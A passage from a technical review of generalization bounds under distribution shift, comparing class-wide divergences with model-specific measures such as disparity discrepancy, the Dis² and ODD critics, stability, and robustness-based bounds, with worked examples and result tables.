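Models with similar source accuracy could differ clearly in performance on the target domain in two later studies, the 2022 optimizer comparison by Naganuma and colleagues and the repeated speech-recognition runs in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026).

The line can even slope downwards. Suppose a digit's shape gives the right label 75% of the time in both domains, while its colour gives the right label 85% of the time in the source and 10% in the target. A model that follows colour on a random share c of images, and shape on the rest, has

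source accuracy = 0.75 + 0.10c,  target accuracy = 0.75 − 0.65c.

Each point of accuracy gained on the source comes with a loss of 6.5 points on the target, so the model with the best source accuracy is the worst one for the target. Colored MNIST has this structure, and in the optimizer comparison the small networks that learned its colour rule did badly on the target.

A class-wide distance can explain neither the lines nor the exceptions. If the labelling rule is shared, this kind of bound limits the difference between source and target accuracy to d, where d is the same for every model. On a plot of target against source accuracy, this is a band of constant width around the diagonal, which can contain a rising line, a falling line or a scattered cloud.

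On a line where the target's probit value is always 0.5 below the source's, a model with 84% accuracy on the source gets 69% on the target, and one with 98% gets 94%. The loss shrinks from 15 points to about 4 while the distance between the domains stays the same. Miller and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on Gaussian data, in which the strength of the correlation depends on how the shift changes the data's covariance (how much the inputs vary in each direction and together). Two shifts could have the same distance but change the covariance differently.

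The bound for the tumour classifiers has to hold even for a model whose accuracy falls from 95% to about 50% at the new hospital, so the distance and the joint error must add up to at least about 0.45. Adding the source risk of 0.05 gives a ceiling on target risk of at least about 0.50, which is the risk of random guessing. The same ceiling applies to the model that keeps its 95% accuracy at the new hospital.

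## Can the shift be measured for the trained model instead of the whole class?

The distance in the bound covers every pair of models in the class, but the proof needs only the pair made up of the trained model f and f\*, the model with the smallest sum of source and target risk. Several newer bounds keep the same framework but cover fewer pairs. The trained model is known, so the difficulty is deciding, without target labels, which models could be f\*.

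### Fixing the trained model

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*, hold f fixed and take the supremum only over its partner g. Their disparity discrepancy is

d_f(S, T) = sup_g [D_T(f, g) − D_S(f, g)],

where D_S and D_T are again the probabilities that two models disagree on a source or target input. The model f\* is one of the candidates for g, so the rise in disagreement between f and f\* is at most d_f. The rest of the original proof stays the same, and

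R_T(f) ≤ R_S(f) + d_f(S, T) + λ.

The new distance is never larger than half the HΔH-divergence, and it can change from one training run to the next. In the earlier example with ten cells, source and target cells alternate, the true threshold is 0.5, and every threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 fits the source perfectly. The two bounds compare as follows:

| Trained threshold | Target risk | Class-wide bound | Bound with f fixed |
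|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The new bound is lowest for the maximum-margin threshold, 0.55, because no threshold that fits the source is more than half a cell away from it. But the perfect threshold gets the same bound as the worst one. No method can tell these two apart without target labels, since the true threshold could be at either end of the gap.

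Fixing f doesn't help when the class is very rich. If the class contains all 1,024 ways of labelling the ten cells, then for every f it contains another model that agrees with f on all source cells and disagrees on all target cells. The disparity discrepancy is then 1 for every f.

Something similar happened with real networks. For tasks with many classes, Zhang and colleagues use a version of the distance that also counts predictions made by a narrow margin. They estimate it by training a second classifier, a two-layer network of width 1,024, on the same features as the first. In transfer from SLR photographs to Amazon product pictures, the estimate reached 1 shortly after training began, which makes the bound vacuous.

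They then trained the features to reduce this distance, as domain-adversarial training does with its own domain classifier. On Office-31, a collection of office objects photographed in three settings, average target accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 76.1% for a network without adaptation. The distance is therefore useful as a training objective, but reducing it doesn't guarantee low target error, because changing the features also changes the joint error.

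### Keeping only models that do well on the source

Zhang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation*, exclude models with high source risk. For a cut-off r, let H_r be the set of models in the class whose source risk is at most r. The localized discrepancy is

d_r(S, T) = sup_{g, g′ in H_r} [D_T(g, g′) − D_S(g, g′)].

If r is larger than the joint error λ, every trained model f in H_r satisfies

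R_T(f) ≤ R_S(f) + d_r(S, T) + λ.

The condition on r ensures that H_r contains f\*, because the source risk of f\* cannot exceed λ. One can also combine the two restrictions by fixing f and searching for its partner in H_r.

An example with threshold classifiers shows how much measuring the shift for the trained model can help. Suppose inputs are uniform between 0.45 and 0.55 in one domain and between 0 and 1 in the other, and the true threshold is 0.5 in both. The class contains every classifier that outputs 1 above some threshold and every classifier that outputs 1 below one.

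| Distance | Narrow source, wide target | Wide source, narrow target |
|---|---|---|
| Half the HΔH-divergence | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Disparity discrepancy of the correct classifier | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Localized discrepancy, r = 0.01 | 0 | 0.18 |

With the narrow source, two good classifiers disagree only on a short interval near 0.5. That interval is ten times as probable in the source as in the target, so moving to the target cannot increase their disagreement. With the wide source, the interval is ten times as probable in the target, so the move can increase it. Like the transfer exponent of Hanneke and Kpotufe, and unlike the HΔH-divergence, the localized discrepancy therefore depends on which distribution is the source and which is the target.

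The localized discrepancy can also show when the source data are insufficient to determine the labels on the target. Suppose the inputs are points in a unit square, the label depends only on the horizontal coordinate, and the class consists of linear classifiers. If the source covers the square and the target is a horizontal line through its middle, the localized discrepancy is 0 for r below 0.25. If the source and target are swapped, it is 1, because data on the line contain no information about how the vertical coordinate affects the label.

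Choosing r is difficult because λ is unknown. In one of the impossibility examples above, a threshold at 0.85 has a source risk of 0.05, and the whole target lies above 0.95. If all target labels are 1, the best joint model is a threshold at 1, and λ is 0.10. The trained threshold at 0.85 then gets every target input wrong, so its target risk is 1. With f fixed and r = 0.11, the localized distance is 0.85 and the bound is 0.05 + 0.85 + 0.10 = 1, which is valid. With r = 0.06, the search excludes the threshold at 1, the distance falls to 0, and the formula gives 0.15, far below the true risk. A slightly too strict cut-off can therefore make the bound invalid. Zhang and colleagues note that a larger r is safer but gives a larger distance.

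Localization also fails when many very different models fit the source. In the class of 1,024 labellings, 32 models have zero source risk, and each disagrees with one of the others on every target cell, so the localized discrepancy is 1 even for r = 0.

### Averaging over a distribution of models

The PAC-Bayes approach replaces the supremum with an average over the posterior ρ, the distribution over models that training determines. *PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers* (2015) defines the domain disagreement as

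dis_ρ(S, T) = |E[D_T(h, h′)] − E[D_S(h, h′)]|,

where h and h′ are two independent draws from ρ. Germain and colleagues introduced this distance in 2013, and *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) uses it again. It is easy to estimate: draw pairs of networks and count how often they disagree on unlabelled inputs from each domain.

The bound follows from a short calculation. On a yes-or-no task, two models disagree exactly when one of them is wrong. The average risk of two random draws is therefore half the probability that they disagree plus the probability that both are wrong. Write e_S and e_T for the probability that both are wrong in each domain. Then

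average target risk ≤ average source risk + ½ dis_ρ(S, T) + |e_T − e_S|.

The additive bound that Breitholtz and Johansson computed has this form, and its last term requires target labels. Unlike λ, this term also depends on ρ, so training can lower the measurable distance while raising this term.

In the ten-cell example, suppose ρ puts half its weight on the threshold at 0.50 and half on the one at 0.60. The average source risk is 0 and the average target risk is 0.1. Half the domain disagreement is 0.05, so unlabelled data are enough to measure half of the increase. The other 0.05 comes from cases where both classifiers drawn from ρ have the threshold at 0.60 and make the same mistakes.

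If ρ contains only one model, two draws never disagree, so the domain disagreement is zero and the last term is the change in that model's risk. The bound is then that target risk is at most source risk plus the difference between the two, which is true but useless. The average of several models is informative only to the extent that their errors differ.

### An early test on discourse parsers

A discourse parser labels how two passages relate, for example whether one gives the cause of the other. In *The Change that Matters in Discourse Parsing*, Atwell, Sicilia and colleagues (2022) tested whether a distance computed for the trained model predicts how much a parser's error changes on new text. They ran more than 2,400 experiments on six datasets, with text from news, biomedical papers, TED talks, Reddit and fiction.

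Their h-discrepancy is nearly the same as the disparity discrepancy, but it takes the absolute value of the change in disagreement. To estimate it, they trained a second classifier to give the parser's own answer on source inputs and the parser's second most likely answer on target inputs. They compared the result with four standard statistics for detecting a difference between two samples. Three compare only the inputs' features, and the fourth compares the parser's output scores.

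Atwell and colleagues report that the h-discrepancy was the best predictor of the change in error, which supports measuring the shift for the trained model. But their experiments varied the datasets as well as the parsers, so a good correlation over all of them doesn't show that the measure can be used to choose between two parsers for the same target. The datasets also follow two annotation schemes, and the team had to map one dataset's labels onto another's. Annotators may therefore have applied different labelling rules, which no distance computed from unlabelled text can detect.

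### Training a critic to find the worst plausible case

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, turn this idea into a ceiling that one can compute for a deep network. They call the method Dis². It starts from the disagreement discrepancy between the trained model f and any other labelling rule g,

Δ(f, g) = D_T(f, g) − D_S(f, g).

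If both domains follow the same true labelling rule y\*, then disagreeing with y\* is the same as being wrong, and

R_T(f) = R_S(f) + Δ(f, y\*).

This equation is exact. The true rule is unknown on the target, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a second classifier, the critic, to make Δ as large as possible. The critic represents a possible true rule under which f would do well on the source and badly on the target.

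The steps are as follows:

1. Train f in the usual way and freeze its features.
2. Train a linear critic on these features, or on f's logits, the raw scores it gives to each class. Reward the critic for agreeing with f on source inputs and for disagreeing with f on target inputs.
3. Repeat with different starting points and settings, and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out data.
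4. Add this discrepancy, measured on held-out data, to the source error and a sampling term.

The second step needs a suitable loss for disagreement. Write g(x)_y for the critic's score for the class y that f predicts. The loss on a target input is

log₂(1 + exp(g(x)_y − average of the critic's other scores)).

If the critic agrees with f, its score for y is at least as high as the average of the others, so the loss is at least 1. Reducing the loss therefore pushes the critic towards disagreement. Rosenfeld and Garg found that losses from earlier work produced smaller discrepancies. If the critic is poorly trained, the measured discrepancy is too small, which makes the ceiling too low.

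Their theorem assumes that the critic g found in this way satisfies Δ(f, g) ≥ Δ(f, y\*), meaning that the critic is at least as pessimistic as the truth. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R_T(f) ≤ R̂_S(f) + Δ̂(f, g) + √( (n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T) ),

where hats mark averages on held-out samples of n_S source and n_T target inputs. The sampling term contains no VC dimension, because the formula only has to hold for one model and one critic, both fixed before the final measurement. With 5,000 inputs from each domain and δ = 0.05, it is about 0.04, compared with 9.7 for the HΔH bound on product reviews.

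Suppose a tumour classifier has a source error of 0.07, and its critic disagrees with it on 3% of source patches and 35% of target patches. With 5,000 independent patches from each domain and δ = 0.01, the upper bound on target error is 0.07 + (0.35 − 0.03) + 0.05 = 0.44, where the 0.05 allows for sampling error. Another training run would produce different features and a different critic, so its bound could differ even if its source error were the same.

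### What the assumption replaces

Instead of a small λ, Dis² needs only one linear critic that implies an increase in the trained network's error at least as large as the true increase. The critic's class need not contain the true rule or anything close to it.

Rosenfeld and Garg point out that the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error. They defend it by arguing that the true labelling rule isn't chosen to make a particular network fail. If it were, they say, networks would have exactly 0% accuracy on the target. Accuracy can fall to 0% in a narrow domain, as it did for at least one of the 100 BERT models of McCoy and colleagues on sentences with subject and object swapped. Even then, the assumption could hold if a linear critic could disagree with the model on nearly all those sentences while agreeing with it on the source.

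The assumption fails in the first impossibility construction of Ben-David and colleagues, where source and target inputs alternate and all the target labels may be flipped. Threshold critics cannot flip the target labels without also flipping the source labels next to them, so the largest discrepancy would be close to 0 even when the target risk is 1. The impossibility theorem therefore still applies to Dis², which assumes that such labellings don't occur.

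### How tight and how reliable Dis² is

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image datasets, including the tumour data from five hospitals, with δ = 0.01. They compared it with several methods that estimate target accuracy without a guarantee. One is the difference of confidences from Guillory and colleagues. Another is average thresholded confidence (ATC), which sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source inputs above it equals the source accuracy. The share of target inputs above the same threshold is then the estimate of target accuracy.

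| Method | Average distance from true error | Ceiling holds | Average distance, adversarial features | Ceiling holds, adversarial features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of confidences | 0.105 | 16.7% | 0.109 | 1.7% |
| ATC | 0.067 | 30.0% | 0.084 | 18.3% |
| Dis² on features | 0.281 | 100% | 0.192 | 100% |
| Dis² on logits | 0.150 | 98.9% | 0.094 | 75.0% |
| Dis² on logits, no sampling term | 0.083 | 75.6% | 0.064 | 41.7% |

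The last two columns cover networks from domain-adversarial training. For all other networks, Dis² on logits gives an upper bound on error that is typically 15 percentage points above the true value and fails in about 1 in 90 cases. The bound stayed informative when accuracy fell by 70%. Some targets had as few as 68 test images, and with 68 images the sampling term alone is at least 0.18.

The other methods are estimates, so they should fall below the true error about half the time. They did so far more often because they tend to overestimate accuracy, especially when it is low. Rosenfeld and Garg also tried adding a safety margin to them, set using the other datasets. With a fixed margin aimed at 95% coverage, ATC matched the average distance of Dis², 0.150, and the true error stayed within its ceiling in 94.4% of cases. But when ATC failed, it overestimated accuracy by almost 9 points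 on average, compared with about 0.1 points for Dis².

The assumption can be checked afterwards using target labels. Among shifts with at least 500 target examples, a very strict test confirmed it in 55.7% of cases for critics on features and 25.7% for critics on logits. The remaining cases were inconclusive, and no experiment proved the assumption false.

The ceiling is much tighter for critics on logits because they have fewer inputs. Rosenfeld and Garg also restricted critics to the features' main directions of variation. The ceilings fell as they removed more directions, until many became invalid. At the other extreme, the distance reached 1 for the two-layer critic in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*. A smaller class of critics therefore gives a tighter ceiling but requires a stronger assumption. The experiments support linear critics on logits for ordinary image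 classifiers, but no theorem identifies the right class for a new task.

The failures on domain-adversarial features were predictable. A critic with discrepancy Δ can also serve as a domain classifier that labels an input "source" if the critic agrees with f and "target" if it doesn't. When the domains are equally common, this classifier is correct on a share (1 + Δ)/2 of inputs. Domain-adversarial training makes the domains hard to separate from their features, so it also prevents the critic from having a large discrepancy. In the example by Zhao and colleagues, any critic on the aligned features would have a discrepancy of 0, and Dis² would give an upper bound near 0 even though the target risk is 1.

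The results pool many datasets and training methods, so they don't show whether Dis² can rank networks trained with different seeds or optimizers on one pair of domains.

### Where the domains overlap

In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) identify a conflict in how Dis² trains its critic. If some inputs are common in both domains, the critic is rewarded for agreeing with f on those from the source and for disagreeing with f on those from the target. They stop rewarding disagreement on these target inputs, because f has learned from many similar examples and should do about as well on them as it does in the source.

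In their definition, an input belongs to the overlap if its density exceeds a cut-off α in both domains. The overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy, or ODD, counts only disagreements outside this region. The new bound has the same form as the Dis² bound but needs two assumptions:

- Outside the overlap, the critic is at least as pessimistic as the truth.
- Inside the overlap, f's errors contribute no more to its target risk than to its source risk.

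The second assumption can fail even if both domains share a labelling rule. Suppose a group of inputs makes up 5% of the source and 50% of the target, and α is low enough that the whole group counts as overlap. If f is wrong on a fifth of the group in each domain, these errors add 0.01 to the source risk but 0.10 to the target risk.

In practice, Mishra and Liu train a domain classifier instead of estimating densities. They multiply the disagreement loss on each target input by the estimated probability that the input comes from the target. In this example, an accurate classifier trained on equal numbers of source and target inputs would give the group a weight of 10/11. Training would still strongly push the critic to disagree on that group, so the method is more conservative than the assumption behind its theorem.

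For any given critic, the ODD bound is no tighter in theory than the Dis² bound. The gain comes from training a less pessimistic critic. On 4,000 artificial datasets with two-dimensional inputs, ODD's advantage grew with the overlap between the domains. Mishra and Liu also reran Dis² on the image benchmarks and added a dataset of online comments. The results for networks without domain-adversarial training were:

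| Method | Average distance from true error | Ceiling holds |
|---|---|---|
| Dis² on features | 0.284 | 100% |
| ODD on features | 0.254 | 98.9% |
| Dis² on logits | 0.153 | 98.9% |
| ODD on logits | 0.119 | 93.4% |

On logits, ODD's ceilings are about 3 percentage points closer to the true error than Dis²'s, but 6.6% of them fail, although δ = 0.01 allows only 1%. The ceilings that fail overestimate accuracy by only 2.9 points on average. Mishra and Liu suspect that they fail because the domain classifier sometimes finds too much overlap. Dis² is the safer choice for someone who needs a ceiling rather than an estimate.

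### Stability and mutual information

Another group of bounds uses properties of the training algorithm instead of searching for a critic. If the algorithm is stable, a single training example has little effect on the model's loss, so the training error is close to the source risk even if the class is very large. But stability alone doesn't limit the additional error on a different domain.

A recent bound for domain generalization shows the gap. Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, considers E source domains with N examples each and a loss between 0 and M. The bound is

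R_T(f) ≤ empirical source risk + β √( ln(1/δ) / (2EN) ) + 2√2 · M · d_JS,

where d_JS is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over all pairs of source and target domains. The number β limits how much f's average loss changes when one source domain is replaced by another.

Training can lower β, for example through a stronger penalty on large weights, but β multiplies only the sampling term. Even with β = 0, the full distance term remains, and it is the same for every trained model. With M = 1 and natural logarithms, the distance term exceeds 1 once d_JS is above 0.354, and it reaches 2.35 for domains with no inputs in common. The bound therefore has the same weakness as one based on total variation.

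The sampling term is also doubtful. Zheng's definition of stability compares one fixed model on two datasets, whereas the usual definition compares the two models that training on them would return. The proof applies to a model chosen before seeing the data, and it rescales the error by the number of examples without justification. Directly applying the inequality that the proof relies on gives β √(E ln(1/δ)/2), which is larger by a factor of E√N. Correcting this would change only the sampling term.

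The survey by Redko and colleagues lists several stability bounds that include no distance between domains. These bounds cover learners that start from a source model and then train on labelled target data, so they avoid the problem by using labels that are missing here.

Mutual information plays a similar role to stability. It measures how much one could learn about the training sample from the final weights. Write I for the mutual information, in natural units, between the weights and a source sample of m examples. For a loss between 0 and 1, a standard single-domain result limits the average gap between source risk and training error to √(I/(2m)). If the domains share a labelling rule, adding total variation extends this to the target:

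average target risk ≤ average training error + √(I/(2m)) + TV(S, T).

Here too, the training algorithm affects only the sampling term.

The earlier example with two weights shows why neither property is enough. Gradient descent from (0, b) ends at (1, b) for every source sample in which x₁ is not always zero. Replacing an example doesn't change the final weights, so the algorithm is perfectly stable and the weights contain no information about the sample. Yet the target risk ranged from 0 to 16 across the three starting points. Any bound that combines stability or mutual information with a fixed distance between the domains is the same for all three runs. The runs differ in how strongly the model responds to x₂, which is never tested on the source data.

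## What does the robustness of the trained model add to the bound?

Algorithmic robustness measures how much the loss of a single trained model differs between two nearby examples. It could therefore capture how the model behaves on inputs that the source data don't contain, which the stability and mutual-information bounds don't measure. Zou and colleagues base their bound on this property.

### Cutting the data space into cells

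Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, introduced the property. Cut the space of all possible examples (x, y) into K cells before looking at the training sample. Training is (K, ε)-robust if, whenever a training example s and any other possible example z lie in the same cell,

|ℓ(f, s) − ℓ(f, z)| ≤ ε,

where ℓ(f, z) is the loss of the trained model f on z. The cells are fixed in advance, but ε depends on the trained model and can change from one run to the next.

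If the loss changes by at most c per unit of distance, cells of diameter γ give ε = cγ. Xu and Mannor also treat neural networks with d layers. If the absolute values of the weights into each unit add up to at most α, and the activation function has a slope of at most β, then changing every input coordinate by at most γ changes the output by at most (αβ)^d γ. This limit doesn't depend on the number of units per layer, so widening the network doesn't raise it as long as α stays the same. However, the limit grows exponentially with depth when αβ is greater than 1. With α = 2, β = 1 and ten layers, it is 1,024γ.

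For new data from the source, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

R_S(f) ≤ R̂_S(f) + ε + M √( (2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n ).

Here R̂_S is the training error, n the number of training examples and M the largest possible loss. A new example has nearly the same loss as the training examples in its cell, and the share of training examples in each cell is close to the cell's probability.

### From cells to target risk

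Zou and colleagues extend this to a different target domain. Write p_i and q_i for the probabilities of cell i in the source and the target, and a_i and b_i for the average loss of f in that cell in the two domains. The source risk is then Σ p_i a_i and the target risk is Σ q_i b_i. The proof has four steps:

1. Adding and subtracting Σ p_i b_i splits the change in risk into two parts: R_T(f) − R_S(f) = Σ (q_i − p_i) b_i + Σ p_i (b_i − a_i).
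2. The change in cell probabilities costs at most M Σ |q_i − p_i|, because no average loss exceeds M.
3. The change of loss inside the cells costs at most ε, because a_i and b_i are averages over the same cell.
4. The probabilities are unknown, so the bound uses the share of each sample that falls in each cell. This adds a sampling error for each domain. Replacing the source risk with the training error adds another, together with a second ε.

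With n examples from each domain, the result is

R_T(f) ≤ R̂_S(f) + M d̂ + 2ε + 3M √( (2K ln 2 + 2 ln(2/δ)) / n ),

where d̂ is the sum over all cells of the absolute difference between the two samples' shares. It ranges from 0 to 2.

A shift that stays inside the cells doesn't change their probabilities, so it adds only ε to the bound. In the earlier example with odd and even decimals, total variation is 1, but cells 0.01 wide have the same probability in both domains. If the loss changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the shift adds only 0.01 to the bound.

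The size of the model does not appear in the bound because the proof involves only f, with no supremum over the class, and the cells divide the data rather than the weights. But a model whose loss changes quickly needs small cells to keep ε low. To get ε = 0.1, a loss with slope 1 allows cells of side 0.1, while a loss with slope 5 needs cells of side 0.02. Dividing a three-dimensional cube of side 1 takes 1,000 of the larger cells or 125,000 of the smaller ones.

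Step 3 needs a slightly stronger condition than the original definition, which limits the loss only relative to a training example. If a cell contains no training example, the definition doesn't limit how much the loss varies there. Zou and colleagues later define ε over every pair of points in a cell, which limits the variation in those cells too.

### What the bound costs

In their synthetic experiment, Zou and colleagues use n = 500 and K = 1,000. With M = 1 and δ = 0.05, the sampling term alone is about 5, although the risk can't exceed 1. Reducing this term to 0.1 would take about 1.25 million examples from each domain.

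The distance has a similar problem. If the probability is spread evenly over the 1,000 cells, two samples of 500 from the same distribution have an expected distance of about 1.35 out of a maximum of 2, because most cells hold at most one example from the two samples combined.

A more direct proof removes much of this cost. The training data determine f, and with it every b_i, before anyone draws the target sample. Give each target example a score equal to the b_i of its cell. These scores are independent and have mean R_T(f), so by Hoeffding's inequality their average is too low by more than M √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ. Using the source sample's shares instead of the target sample's changes the average score by at most ½ M d̂. In any cell that holds training examples, b_i exceeds their average loss by at most ε. Therefore

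R_T(f) ≤ R̂_S(f) + ½ M d̂ + ε + M √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

This version includes ε only once, requires only the original definition of robustness, and has a sampling term of 0.055 in the experiment. A larger number of cells still inflates d̂. With evenly spread data, chance differences add 0.67 to the bound even if the domains are identical.

The next table gives the number of examples each version needs from each domain, for evenly spread data and cells of side 0.1:

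| Dimensions | Cells | Published bound: sampling term of 0.1 | Direct version: chance differences add 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 19,000 | 320 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1.25 million | 32,000 |
| 10 | 10^10 | 12 trillion | 320 billion |

A 96-by-96 colour patch has 27,648 dimensions, so cutting its raw pixel values into small cells is hopeless under either version.

### The synthetic comparison

The experiment follows a design by Sagawa and colleagues. Each input has 100 "core" coordinates, each equal to the label y (−1 or 1) plus noise of variance 100, and 100 "spurious" coordinates, each equal to another attribute a (also −1 or 1) plus noise of variance 1. The attribute agrees with y for 90% of examples in the source but only half in the target. Averaging the spurious coordinates reveals the attribute almost perfectly, so a model that predicts y from that average alone is right about 90% of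 the time in the source and 50% in the target.

Zou and colleagues trained logistic regression on random features of the inputs and varied the number of features. The worst-group error, which is the highest error among the four combinations of y and a, hardly changed as the models grew. The sampling term of their bound stayed constant, while that of the baseline, a bound based on the HΔH-divergence, kept rising. They also varied the share of source examples in which a agrees with y, and report that their distance and bound followed the shift and were tighter than the baseline.

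The robustness bound is tighter only in a limited sense. For a model with 500 features, the baseline's formula gives a sampling term for the divergence of almost 15, if the model's complexity is also taken to be 500. The robustness bound's sampling term is 5. Both bounds allow a model that gets every target example wrong, but the comparison does show that the baseline's bound grows with the size of the model, while the robustness bound doesn't. Both bounds limit the average error, whereas the experiment measures the error of the worst group, which can be up to four times the target average.

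### Where the target labels enter

Each cell is a set of input-label pairs. Xu and Mannor, for instance, cut the input space into small regions and then split each region by label. Counting the target examples in each cell therefore requires target labels.

Dividing only the inputs, as Zou and colleagues did in the experiment, avoids this. They projected each input onto three random directions and cut the resulting space into cells. Unlabelled target data are then enough to measure d̂, but ε has to cover every label that can occur in a cell. The noise in this experiment makes both labels possible at any input, so any prediction by f is right for one label and wrong for the other. Under the 0–1 loss, ε is therefore 1 and both versions of the bound are vacuous.

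The same choice arises in the first impossibility construction of Ben-David and colleagues, where source and target inputs alternate and the target labels are either all 0 or all 1. If the cells divide only the inputs, the distance is close to 0 in both cases. For a model that always outputs 0, ε is 0 in one case and 1 in the other, and the learner can't tell which case it is in.

The earlier example with two weights shows both what robustness adds and why it is hard to use. Training from (0, b) ends at (1, b), the correct output is x₁ + x₂, and x₂ is always 0 in the source. Suppose x₂ is 2 or −2 in the target, which gives it the same variance of 4 as before. The squared loss on a correctly labelled example is (b − 1)² x₂². Let the cells divide the range of x₁ and ignore x₂. The cells then have the same probability in both domains, and ε = 4(b − 1)²:

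| Starting value b | Target risk | Class-wide bound | Source risk + ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 144 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 144 | 0 |
| 3 | 16 | 144 | 16 |

The robustness term, ε, ranks the three runs correctly because here it equals their target risks. But computing ε requires knowing the correct output when x₂ is 2 or −2, which can't be determined from the source data. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that ε is intractable without access to the target distribution, and they replace it with a limit based on sharpness, which one can compute from the training data.

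### The missing joint error

Zou and colleagues also offer an alternative for models that aren't robust, for which K would have to grow without limit. Their Corollary 3.2 states that

|R_T(f) − R_S(f)| ≤ ½ d_HΔH(S, T),

with no joint error. This isn't true in general. In the earlier example of the relabelled patches, the HΔH-divergence is 0, but a model with a source risk of 0 has a target risk of 0.1. The proof treats the set of inputs that f gets wrong as a set on which two models in the class disagree. That is justified if the class contains the true labelling rule and both domains share it, in which case the joint error is 0 anyway.

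The appendix includes the joint error when it restates the baseline as Proposition C.6, but the experiments set it to zero, which is impossible for the synthetic data. The average of the 100 core coordinates equals *y* plus noise of variance 1, so a classifier using only these coordinates is wrong at least 16% of the time. In the target, *a* gives no information about *y*, so no classifier can do better. In the source, the best classifier using both kinds of coordinates still has an error of 7%. The joint error is therefore at least 0.16 + 0.07 = 0.23.

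The omission lowers the baseline, so it doesn't explain why the robustness bound was tighter. But because of the omission, the corollary can't safely replace the robustness bound when that bound is too large.

### Counting only the occupied cells

Xu and Mannor left the dependence on √K as an open problem. Later work showed that it is unavoidable for some distributions, those that spread their probability over many cells. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, get around this by counting the cells that contain at least one training example. If there are T such cells, the sampling term for source risk becomes

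ζ [ (√2 + 1) √( T ln(2K/δ) / n ) + 2T ln(2K/δ) / n ],

where ζ is the largest loss of the trained model. The total number of cells now appears only inside a logarithm. In addition, ζ replaces a maximum over the whole class, which helps with losses such as squared error.

The gain depends on how many cells are empty. Kawaguchi and colleagues projected several image collections to a few random dimensions and divided the projected space into 100 cells. With about 60,000 training images, fewer than 30 cells were occupied. For 100 cells with T = 30 occupied, ζ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the new term is about 0.16 and the old one is 0.05. If there are 10^10 cells and still only 30 are occupied, the new term is about 0.31 and the old one is 481.

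For the bound to be informative, T must also be small compared with n. If every training image has a cell to itself, T equals n and the new term is far above 1. Kawaguchi and colleagues found in experiments on raw pixels that T was tiny relative to K, but that alone isn't enough. They also prove that T grows only like a power of ln n when the cell probabilities, sorted from largest to smallest, fall off exponentially.

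Their theorem covers only new data from the source, but concentrated data also tighten the bound under a shift, because cells that are empty in both samples add nothing to d̂. If the data in the synthetic experiment were spread evenly over 30 of the 1,000 cells, chance differences would add about 0.14 to the direct version of the bound, instead of 0.67. A target example in a cell with no source examples would still count in full.

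*Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) notes that this work improved the sampling term but left the role of ε unchanged, and that a model can generalize well even if the algorithm that trained it is not robust. One reason is that ε is a maximum over all the cells, so the worst cell alone determines it.

In the ten-cell example, source and target cells alternate, and the true threshold is 0.5. Joining each source cell to the target cell on its right gives five wider cells, each with the same probability in both domains. A trained threshold of 0.55 misclassifies only the points between 0.5 and 0.55, so the target risk is 0.1. But those points share a wider cell with correctly classified training points, so ε is 1 under the 0–1 loss, and the bound is also 1.

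Xu and Mannor's relaxed version, pseudo-robustness, allows the condition to fail for some training examples and assigns each of them the maximum loss M. In the ten-cell example, a fifth of the training examples lie in the bad cell, so the bound falls from 1 to 0.2. The bound is also 0.2 for a threshold at 0.60, and it is 0 for the perfect threshold. Unlike the disparity discrepancy, it distinguishes these two thresholds, but only because it uses the correct labels between 0.5 and 0.6, where there are no source data.

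Xu and Mannor also prove that a weak form of robustness is both necessary and sufficient for generalization. It requires that the average loss on most large samples from the training distribution not exceed the training loss by much. This is close to the definition of generalization, and it does not limit the loss on data from a different distribution.

### Smooth losses and small movements

The Wasserstein distance gives a bound without cells. An equivalent way to define it is as the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn the source into the target. The Lipschitz constant L of the loss is the fastest rate at which it changes with distance. Moving an example by a distance r changes its loss by at most L·r, so averaging over all the movements gives

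R_T(f) ≤ R_S(f) + L · W(S, T).

If the average movement is 0.02, the risk can rise by at most 0.1 for a model whose loss has L = 5, and by at most 0.02 for one with L = 1. Because L depends on the trained model while the distance between the domains is fixed, two networks with the same source risk can have different upper bounds on their target risk.

The 0–1 loss jumps at the decision boundary and has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the bound needs a smoother loss. The Wasserstein distance is also hard to estimate. In D dimensions (for D above 2), the sampling error generally shrinks only as n^(−1/D), where n is the number of samples, so halving the error in ten dimensions takes about 1,000 times as much data.

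L has the same difficulty as ε, because the slope of the loss depends on how the correct label changes as well as on the model. The slope of the model can be limited using its weights, whereas the slope of the labels has to be assumed. Take the two-weight example again, with absolute error as the loss. Each input moves by 2 along x₂. The model's slope in that direction is |b| and the slope of the correct output is 1, so the loss can change by at most |b| + 1 per unit:

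| b | Ceiling, 2(&#124;b&#124; + 1) | True target risk, 2&#124;b − 1&#124; |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |

All three upper bounds are valid, but the model that ignores x₂ has the lowest, below that of the perfect model. A model that doesn't respond to a feature can be smooth, but it is wrong when the labels depend on that feature, so low sensitivity is an advantage only in directions that don't affect the label.

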